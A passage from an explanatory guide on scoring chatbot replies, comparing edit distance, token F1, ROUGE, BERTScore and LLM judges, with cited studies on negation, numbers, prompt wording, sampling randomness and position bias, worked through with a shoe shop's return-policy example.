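If the correct answer is "30 days", both "60 days" and the typing error "30 dys" are one character away and have a similarity of 0.86. A threshold that allows a one-character error in an answer of this length therefore accepts the wrong number of days, and a stricter one accepts only exact matches. "A month" has a similarity of 0, so any threshold above 0 rejects it.

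Writing the reference as a full sentence makes the problem worse. "You can return shoes within 60 days" differs from the version with "30" by one character in 35, which gives a similarity of 0.97 and a token F1 of 0.86. Sentences with reordered words can also score too high. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) uses "The cat sat on a mat" as an example reference. ROUGE and edit distance typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" above "My cat sat on a rug", and token F1 gives the nonsensical sentence a perfect 1.

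Researchers have used very different ROUGE-L thresholds for accepting an answer. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) list earlier papers that use 0.5 and others that try values from 0.1 to 1.0. They had four people label each of 450 model answers to factual questions and compared the labels with the results of several scorers. ROUGE-L's agreement with people depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold changed with the dataset and answer length. A badly chosen threshold gave nearly every answer the same label.

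LLM judges agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which passes a reply only if it contains every word of the reference in the same order. This is like containment match but allows gaps between the words, so it also passes replies that negate the reference answer or include it in a list of guesses.

### What embeddings repair

A neural network can learn to give similar embeddings to words and sentences with related meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A program can compare two texts using one embedding for each whole text or separate embeddings for smaller pieces.

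BERTScore compares them piece by piece. The network splits both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. The program then matches every token to the most similar token in the other text:

- R = the average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity with any token in the reply
- P = the average, over the reply's tokens, of the highest cosine similarity with any token in the reference
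- BERTScore F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Embeddings help with paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues use the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because it counts only identical words. With embeddings, "imported" can get credit for being close in meaning to "foreign", and "month" can get some for being close to "days".

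BERTScore values tend to fall within a narrow range, so 0.85 may be a poor score. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues compute the average score b of randomly paired sentences and rescale each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). This spreads the values out but leaves their order unchanged, so a wrong reply that scored above a correct one still does.

### Negation and changed numbers

A one-word change is often enough to reverse a statement, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. In the test pairs in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a statement and its reversal typically shared about 72% of the distinct words in the two texts, compared with only 6% for a full paraphrase. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" and the same instruction with "Administer" in place of "Withhold" had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

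Frias also tested the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building LLM applications, which passes an answer if its cosine similarity is at least 0.8. The grader passed 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by only 0.025 to 0.175. By the formula for measured gaps between systems, a true gap of 20 points between two chatbots would be measured as 0.5 to 3.5 points.

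Embeddings carry some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equally high word overlap, the two best models scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But real replies vary in how much wording they share with the reference, and the best threshold moved by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with similar and different wording. The test had only 80 pairs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but other work shows the same weakness. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), one embedding model gave "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" a similarity of 0.96, but gave "Stage II cancer" and "Stage 2 cancer" only 0.92.

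The same problem occurs with longer texts. *MedMeta* (2026) had models write conclusions from medical studies, once with real and once with negated evidence. Average BERTScores against the true conclusions ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with the real evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated evidence. Four of the six model set-ups scored slightly higher with the negated evidence.

Changed numbers are at least as hard to catch. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a BERTScore of 0.97 between sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% increase in revenue. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored higher against the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than with 3.56% (0.964). The network splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", so no single token represents its value. But "4" can match "40" because they look alike. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) also found that embedding similarity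 between numbers can follow shared characters more closely than numerical distance.

BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to how much a number changes. When Huang and colleagues randomly changed a number in a sentence, BERTScore gave the smallest change a higher similarity score than the largest in 92% of cases. It was much less accurate when comparing changes across different sentences, at 67% for random changes and 48% for changes made by rule, such as adding a decimal place or shifting a date. A pass threshold depends on comparisons across sentences, because it applies one cut-off to replies to many different questions.

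Matching a question directly to an answer doesn't help either. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number (20% and 5% in this example). The models averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### One message, many good replies

Suppose the reference reply to the customer with damaged shoes is "Please send us a photo of the damage". "I'm sorry! Would you like a refund or a new pair?" is also a good reply, but its token F1 is 0 after normalisation. "Please send us the cost of the damage" makes no sense but scores 0.83. Many different replies can suit the same message, which *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) calls the one-to-many problem. More references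 help, but no list covers every good reply. Embeddings don't solve the problem, because asking for a photo and offering a refund mean different things.

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) measured how much this matters, using 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for Ubuntu, a computer operating system. For each conversation, they collected five possible next replies: one picked at random, three chosen or written by different programs, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated all 200 replies from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the conversation. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the others. The median kappa between raters was about 0.55.

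The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. METEOR is a word-overlap measure that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word.

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

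No automatic measure correlated with human ratings at a statistically significant level on the Ubuntu replies, even though the replies ranged from random to human-written, which should have made good and bad ones easy to tell apart. BLEU-4 was close to zero for nearly every reply, and its correlation on Twitter came from a small correction that gives some credit for shorter matches. The figures for the raters compare ratings averaged over about a dozen people, so one person's ratings would match less closely.

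The embedding measures still showed clear differences between dialogue systems, with narrow confidence intervals. On Ubuntu, the average-embedding score was 0.65 for one system and 0.13 for another. This gap does not prove that the first system was better, because the same measure had no significant relation to people's ratings of single replies. The chatbots and embeddings of 2016 were primitive by today's standards, but more recent studies of fluent chatbots also find weak correlations with people's ratings.

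### Comparisons with people since 2025

For *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) collected replies from seven LLMs to 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases. Three specialist physicians rated each reply's accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. They rated GPT-4's replies highest, at 4.77 on average, so the researchers used them as reference answers and tested the scorers on the other 150 replies.

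| Scorer | Spearman correlation with physicians |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.240 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.325 |
| BLEU | 0.361 |
| BERTScore | 0.406 |
| Four open-weight LLM judges with the reference | 0.506 to 0.608 |
| GPT-4o judge with the reference | 0.727 |
| GPT-4 judge with the reference | 0.758 |

The physicians ranked DeepSeek-R1-8B last of the six models, but Gemma 2 scored lowest on all four similarity measures. The models' average BERTScores were all between 0.84 and 0.88, although their average ratings from the physicians ranged from 2.64 to 3.53.

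GPT-4 wrote the references it used as a judge, which may have given it an advantage. That can't explain the whole difference, because its correlation was still at least 0.66 when it judged without a reference. The four similarity measures may also have rewarded replies that sounded like GPT-4, since they scored replies only against GPT-4's answers.

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Institutional Information Chatbot Responses Using a Preliminary Human-Scored Analytic Rubric* (Lumbantoruan, Sinaga and colleagues, 2026), 75 students rated ChatGPT's replies to questions about their college on a four-point scale. The researchers compared 44 of the replies with checked reference answers. The Pearson correlation with the students' ratings was 0.39 for ROUGE-L and 0.26 for SacreBLEU, a standard implementation of BLEU. ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.12 for the ten replies rated on accuracy and 0.62 for the 11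 rated on clarity, but these samples are too small to show that the two correlations really differ.

Lumbantoruan and colleagues chose up to four replies per question so that the sample covered every rating from 1 to 4. Most of the accuracy ratings in the full data were 4s. The correlation could well be lower in ordinary use, where most replies are good.

Overlap measures do better when a good answer has to use particular terms. *BenGER* (2026) compared scorers with human grades on 45 solutions to German legal problems. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR correlated with the grades at 0.68 to 0.72, while sentence embeddings reached only 0.32. Some correlation was expected because the graders marked the solutions against the same reference that the scorers used. Solution length explained part of the correlation, but not all of it.

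### Typing errors, names and near-verbatim text

Edit distance is most useful when the reference fixes the wording and the likely errors are misspellings. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced ANLS, a score for questions about text in photographs, where a program may misread a letter. An answer receives its edit similarity if the normalised distance is no more than 0.5, and otherwise 0. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) still used ANLS as the official measure for two sets of questions about documents and infographics. Partial credit is reasonable for a misread letter, but ANLS would also give "60 days" 0.86 of a point.

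Edit distance also works well for names. "Jonathon Smith" and "Jonathan Smith" have a similarity of 0.93, so they would match at a threshold of 0.9. Short names are riskier, since "Iran" and "Iraq" also differ by one letter. If the possible answers form a closed list, such as the shop's products, it is safer to find the entry closest to the reply and pass the reply only if that entry is the correct one.

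Fuzzy matching can also check whether a chatbot has reproduced a fixed text, such as a warranty notice. In a notice of 300 characters, a similarity threshold of 0.99 allows three wrong characters. Dropping the word "not" and a space takes four edits and lowers the similarity to 0.987, so a threshold of 0.98 would accept a notice with its meaning reversed.

Huang and colleagues suggest combining embeddings with an explicit comparison of numbers, which also works with edit distance. If the shop requires the digits to match exactly and allows one wrong letter elsewhere, "30 dys" passes and "60 days" fails, but "You have a month" also fails.

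## How an LLM judge reaches a score, and the grading errors it makes

An LLM judge can accept "You have a month", but its verdict also depends on the wording of the prompt, the program that reads its output and chance in how the model writes. The same reply can get a different score if any of these changes.

### The parts of a judge call

The scoring program fills in a prompt for each reply and sends it to the model. The shop could use this one:

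```
You are grading a reply from a shop's chatbot.
Judge only what the reply tells the customer about the return period.

When the reference answer is a period of time, an LLM judge should pass a reply that gives that period. It should accept everyday equivalents, such as "a week" for "7 days", and ignore extra detail. It should fail a reply that gives another period, rejects the reference answer, offers several periods or gives none.

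Treat the reference answer as correct, even if it looks unusual.

Conversation: {conversation}
Reference answer: {reference}
Reply to grade: {reply}

First compare the reply with the reference in one or two sentences.
Then write a last line with only "Verdict: PASS" or "Verdict: FAIL".
```

A judge that follows these criteria gives the same verdicts as the shop's staff:

| Reply | What decides the verdict | Verdict |
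|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | It equals the reference | PASS |
| "You have a month" | The criteria accept everyday equivalents | PASS |
| "Not 30 days but 60" | It rejects the reference | FAIL |
| The long paragraph | It gives the right period, and the rest is extra detail | PASS |

The verdicts match because the criteria contain the staff's decisions. Without the line about equivalents, the model might count a month as 30 days in one run and not in the next. The long paragraph also includes an instruction to customers not to wear the shoes outside. The prompt contains nothing to check this against, so the PASS covers only the return period.

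The comparison comes before the verdict because a language model writes its output in order, so an explanation written after the verdict can't change it. The judge prompt in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) asks for a JSON object (text with named fields) for each answer to a finance question. The overall score comes first, followed by the extracted answer, its unit and several subscores, so unless the model reasons beforehand, it chooses the overall score before it writes down the parts. Developers can still use the later fields to see whether the judge misread the number or the unit.

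A parser, usually a few lines of code, then turns the judge's text into a score. Here it also combines several calls:

```
function judge_score(conversation, reply, reference, runs):
    passes = 0
    fails = 0
    repeat "runs" times:
        output = call_model(fill_in(prompt, conversation, reply, reference))
        line = last line of output
        if line is "Verdict: PASS": add 1 to passes
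        else if line is "Verdict: FAIL": add 1 to fails
        else: log an unreadable output
    if passes equals fails: return UNDECIDED
    return PASS if passes > fails, otherwise FAIL
```

The parser reads only the last line because the judge's comparison may mention both verdicts, but it still depends on the judge following the format. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also tried a small open model, Vicuna-13B, as a judge. Depending on the prompt, 22.5% to 78.8% of its outputs had the wrong format. Many of these stated a clear preference, but in an ordinary sentence that the parser could not read.

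Newer models have this problem less often, but they still have it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks. When a Claude Sonnet model had to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19, 22% of its outputs were unreadable and the provider flagged another 25% as refusals. Most other judges had almost none of either. Counting such outputs as fails would lower a chatbot's score for the judge's mistake, while dropping them could remove a particular kind of question from the test. Reporting them separately is safest.

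Some scorers average the calls rather than taking a vote. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used a scorer that sends the judge the question, the reply and the reference in two prompts, each with a different order. Each call returns 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for a full match. If the two scores are S₁ and S₂, the final score is (S₁/4 + S₂/4) / 2. A final score of 0.5 can mean two partial matches, or one full match and one non-match. Developers need to keep the separate scores to tell these cases apart.

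### One reply, two replies or a list of criteria

Judges can work pointwise or pairwise, and either kind can use a reference answer, a rubric or both. The table shows how many calls each format needs for n systems and q questions.

| Format | What it can detect | What it can miss | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Whether a reply meets the criteria | Differences between replies with the same score | nq |
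| Pairwise | Which of two replies is better | Whether either reply is good enough | n(n − 1)q / 2 |
| Reference-guided | Conflicts with a known answer | Errors in the reference, and good replies it doesn't cover | As for pointwise or pairwise |
| Rubric-based | Which requirements a reply meets | Faults that no criterion mentions | nq, or more if each criterion has its own call |

With MT-Bench's 80 questions and one verdict per question, six systems need 480 pointwise calls or 1,200 pairwise calls. Twenty systems need 1,600 or 15,200, and judging every pair in both orders to control for order effects raises the pairwise total to 30,400. Adding a twenty-first system takes 80 more pointwise calls, or 1,600 more pairwise calls in a single order. Comparing each system only with a fixed baseline takes fewer calls than comparing every pair, but it does little to distinguish two systems that both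 beat the baseline almost every time.

Scores and pairwise verdicts can also disagree. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies from 1 to 10, converted the scores into preferences and compared these with GPT-4's pairwise verdicts. On the opening questions, the two formats agreed on 97% of the pairs where neither produced a tie. With ties included, agreement fell to 70%. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes cases in which the lower-scored reply wins a direct comparison. Pairwise verdicts can also form a circle, in which reply A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits all three verdicts.

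Rubrics are most useful for open-ended replies. For the customer whose shoes arrived damaged, the shop's rubric could require the reply to offer a refund or a replacement, explain the next step and avoid charging for postage. A reply could meet all three criteria and still promise a refund within the hour, which the shop can't deliver. The judge would miss this unless the rubric had a criterion about promises.

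The judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives 0 or 1 point for each criterion and returns the total between marked brackets. The parser reads only that total, so it cannot detect a skipped criterion or an addition error. Asking for each criterion's score separately and adding the scores in code would avoid this. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a test of finance agents, scores each statement in its rubric from 0 to 1, with partial credit such as 0.25 or 0.5. It scores accuracy only on questions about company records. For research on companies, where the truth can be disputed or change quickly, it scores whether the reply is grounded in its sources.

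### Wrong answers that GPT-4 could have corrected

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, each with answers from two weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, which made 20 cases. The table shows how often it called a wrong answer correct.

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Default comparison | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then compare | 6 of 20 |
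| Compare the answers with a reference | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 could solve some of these problems itself. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. When asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280. As a judge, it was given the answers $115 and $295. It first wrote that $295 was correct, then correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but gave their sum as $295.

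A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, which for a judge includes the replies it is grading. A wrong answer in one of those replies can therefore make the same answer more likely in the judge's own working. In the book example, GPT-4 also named a winner before doing any arithmetic, which probably biased its calculation towards that reply's answer.

Having the judge solve the problem first helps only partly, because the replies are still in the prompt. In another example, the task was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. GPT-4 found the correct answer, 19, when asked directly. When told to solve the problem before judging, it repeated one reply's working almost word for word and reached the same wrong total of 20.

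GPT-4 wrote the reference answer in this test itself, in a separate call that did not include the replies. A solution that the wrong answers had not influenced was therefore enough to cut the errors from 14 to 3, without any outside knowledge. The test used only ten questions, so the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance.

Reasoning before the verdict seems to help a judge most when the grading requires working something out. Bavaresco (2025) tested judges on many kinds of language tasks and found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably improve their agreement with people. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found no gain when judges checked summaries for factual errors.

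### References for stronger judges

Current models rarely make such arithmetic mistakes, so they need less help with school maths, but they still can't grade facts they don't know. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts on whether replies were correct with those of human annotators. The judges had no reference, one they had written themselves or one written by a person. Without a correct reference, they agreed well with the annotators only on questions the judges could answer. References written by experts largely solved the problem.

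Having the judge write its own reference answer therefore helps when it could solve the problem but the replies might mislead it. It doesn't help with the shop's return period, which a model can't work out by reasoning. If the judge wrongly writes "14 days" as its reference, it will mark every correct reply as wrong.

A correct reference helps only if the judge uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges do so by replacing the correct references for factual questions with wrong ones. Each judge had instructions to grade against the reference it received, so it should have passed a reply that matched the wrong reference and failed the originally correct reply. The table shows the results on science questions when the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

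| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half the replies matched the swapped reference, so a judge that rejected every reply would score 50%. Most of the errors were rejections of replies that matched. The judges' accuracy hardly fell when the swapped reference was the answer the judge itself would have given, so they were able to follow the instructions. They failed when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training.

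Larger models were not consistently better, and detailed instructions, worked examples and a request to reason first all failed to solve the problem. Telling the judge to treat the reference as correct, as the shop's prompt does, might therefore have little effect on a model like GPT-4o. GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on each of the four question sets, which suggests that newer judges have much less of this weakness.

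The swapped references were deliberately wrong, and many were absurd. Ordinary tests are most like this when a fact has changed since the judge was trained, such as who holds an office or a record. The shop's return period is less risky, because a model is unlikely to have learned a strong answer about one shop.

### Conversations with several turns

Many replies make sense only with the messages before them. If the customer asks about returns and then asks "And for boots?", the judge needs to see the first question to understand the second.

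Zheng and colleagues first put the two turns of each MT-Bench conversation into separate prompts, but GPT-4 had trouble finding the earlier replies that the follow-up question referred to. One user asked for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, then for a detailed plan for the second example. Assistant A had listed Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory* second and wrote a plan for it. GPT-4 marked this as a mistake because the *Mona Lisa* was second in assistant B's list.

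The researchers then put both complete conversations into one prompt, A's followed by B's, and told the judge to focus on the follow-up. They report that this greatly reduced the confusion, but they give no error rates. The prompt is also longer, because it includes two questions and four replies for each verdict.

### Repeated runs

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the choice is. If token i has a raw score zᵢ, its probability is

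pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a judge would write PASS with probability 0.6 and FAIL with probability 0.4 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of PASS to 0.69, and that probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. When the temperature is set to exactly 0, the software always takes the most likely token.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of three open-weight judges three times with identical prompts and settings. The judges checked summaries for factual errors and picked the better conversation in pairs from MT-Bench, with ties allowed. The table shows how consistent each judge was across its three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

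| Judge | Summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version based on Qwen) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench pairs. Its agreement across runs was not much higher than the agreement between people on these pairs, which was 0.48. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found similar variation when judges gave single replies a numerical rating.

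Random changes of verdict partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of replies, but they matter when the shop uses a judge to decide whether to send a single reply. They also matter when developers rerun a test after a small change to the chatbot, because some replies will switch between pass and fail even if their text is identical.

### Equivalent prompts

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the judge's instruction. One of their prompts reads, "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another reads, "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." They sent each of 880 items to the judge twice with one wording and twice with another. They subtracted the judge's self-agreement on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings, so that variation between runs would not count as an effect of the wording.

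For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence rating on 99.8% of repeated prompts but only 79.2% of reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. The table shows the average drop, excluding judges that agreed with themselves on less than 90% of a task's items.

| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
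| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better reply | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

Much of the instability in the coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 and 5 into "high", the loss fell to 7.4 points. Most of the ratings that changed moved by only one point, which has little effect on an average but can change whether a reply passes. A pass-or-fail question is therefore more stable, although it gives less detail.

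For the two tasks with a choice between A and B, the estimates were too uncertain for the researchers to show that the loss exceeded two points, their threshold for a meaningful effect. The study included no OpenAI models. A program checked that each pair of prompts asked for the same set of answers, but no independent person confirmed that the prompts meant the same thing. The researchers had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its supposedly equivalent prompts had reversed the meaning of yes and no.

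Newer models can be more stable. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points on coherence and 1.6 on true-or-false statements. Size does not reliably predict stability, since the largest of three Qwen 3 models was not consistently more stable than the smaller ones.

Repeating each prompt does not remove the effect of its wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent pairwise prompts 20 times each on ten questions and compared the majority verdicts. The verdicts matched on eight questions with GPT-4o-mini and seven with GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions is a small sample, and some of the differences may be due to chance, because the majority can easily switch when a judge is almost evenly split. Running several wordings would at least show developers which verdicts depend on the wording.

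### What temperature 0 can and can't fix

At temperature 0, a judge that gives PASS a probability of 0.6 should write PASS every time. This raises its accuracy from 60% to 100% if the reply is good, but lowers it from 40% to 0% if the reply is bad. Rerunning the judge also no longer shows that it was nearly undecided.

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared sampled verdicts with human labels on the summaries and then turned sampling off. The table gives balanced accuracy.

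| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but the losses compared with a single sampled run are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The evidence is clearer that a majority vote over several runs helped all three judges. When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, its runs can follow different lines of reasoning, so the others can outvote a mistake in one. With sampling off, the judge follows one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the verdict it would reach most often with sampling on.

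Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs, because small numerical differences in the provider's computers can change which token ranks highest. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. But in *JudgeSense*, one DeepSeek judge repeated only 63% of its coherence ratings at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5's repeat rate on the same task fell from 99.8% to 68.4% when it ran inside an agent program that sent 50 items at a time and offered no control over temperature. Developers therefore need to measure repeatability in the software that will run the judge.

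High repeatability is not evidence that a judge's verdicts are right. The Claude Sonnet judge in *JudgeSense* repeated 99% of its coherence ratings but matched the human rating exactly on only 45.2% of summaries, the best result of all 25 judges. A program that always answered "4" would have scored 34.8%. Exact matches on a five-point scale are a strict test, but the same pattern appears with simple choices. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts more reliably than any other judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult reply pairs labelled for which reply is objectively correct, its kappa with the labels was only 0.29.

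## Position bias

A judge has position bias if it favours a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers test for this by swapping the replies and asking again, since rerunning the same prompt leaves the order unchanged. If a judge prefers "30 days" to the long paragraph when "30 days" comes first, but prefers the paragraph when the paragraph comes first, researchers can tell without a human label that at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

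### Three measures that can disagree

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the two replies swap places. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists "conflict rate" as another name for this measure, and "position consistency" as a name for the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same reply in both orders.

The win-rate bias is how far the first slot's win rate is from one half, counting all verdicts in both orders. Each reply appears once in each slot, so a difference in quality can't favor either slot.

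The identical-reply test gives the judge two copies of the same reply, so any preference between them must come from position or from the label on the slot.

Suppose the shop has a judge compare two chatbots on 100 questions in both orders, with no ties allowed, and the judge picks a different winner on 40 questions when the order is swapped. The flip rate is 40% regardless of which position the judge favors on those questions, but the win-rate bias depends on which position it favors.

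| | 20 pairs always go to the first slot, 20 to the second | All 40 always go to the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| First-slot wins on the 60 consistent pairs | 60 of 120 | 60 of 120 |
| First-slot wins on the 40 inconsistent pairs | 40 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| First slot's win rate | 50% | 70% |
| Win-rate bias | 0 | 0.20 |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |

If the first slot wins both times on F pairs out of N, and the second slot wins both times on S pairs, then

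flip rate = (F + S) / N

win-rate bias = |F − S| / 2N

The win-rate bias can therefore be at most half the flip rate. It can be 0 even when order affects the verdicts, because preferences for the two slots can cancel out. A high flip rate doesn't prove that a judge favours a slot, since a judge that chose at random would flip on about half the pairs. A judge can pass the identical-reply test by detecting that the replies are the same and calling a tie, but it can't do this when they differ slightly.

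### Large effects in 2023

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question in MT-Bench twice, which produced pairs of answers so similar that even people sometimes couldn't choose between them. Three LLM judges then compared each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot | Unreadable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
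| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0% | 1.2% |

The researchers also report that LLM judges always called a tie between two identical replies, so even the most biased judge would have looked unbiased on the identical-reply test.

Position bias shrank when one reply was clearly better. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5% of pairs when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, but on 98.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on maths and coding questions to 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities.

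Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that the order of the replies alone could decide which chatbot won. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 each judge Vicuna-13B against ChatGPT on 80 questions, using a prompt that included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won on 2 questions when its replies came first and on 66 when they came second. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna's win rate was 51.3% when its replies came first and 23.8% when they came second.

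GPT-4 gave Vicuna a win rate of 92.5% against Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, whichever answer came first. Swapping the order changed its verdict on four of the 80 pairs, but the changes cancelled out.

### Smaller effects in 2026, with exceptions

Norman and colleagues measured the win-rate bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They also measured flip rates for most of these judges, and the median was 0.09 on MT-Bench and 0.17 on JudgeBench. The table shows seven of the judges. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs of the same prompt.

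| Judge | Win-rate bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.156 | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.977 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.380 | 0.959 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 | 0.954 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.988 |
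| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 | 0.992 |

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B changed their verdicts on almost the same share of MT-Bench pairs when the replies swapped order, but their win-rate biases differed almost tenfold. MiniMax was also the least repeatable judge in the study, so some of its changes were probably random and would have happened without a swap.

The win-rate figures may not reflect position bias alone. If every verdict names a winner, a judge's bias cannot exceed half its flip rate. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures exceed this limit, including Qwen, which has a bias of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189. Ties may be the reason, since judges could call them on MT-Bench. If a judge calls a tie 20% of the time and splits its other verdicts evenly between the slots, the first slot wins 40% of the time. Measured as a distance from one half, this gives a bias of 0.10, even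 though the judge favours neither slot.

Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Sadman Kabir Soumik, 2026) used the identical-reply test on five judges. Each judge saw 50 pairs of identical replies and could declare a tie. No judge's rates of choosing the first and second copy differed by more than 0.04. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible in these models, probably because of better training. But the 2023 judges would have passed this test too, so it can't show an improvement.

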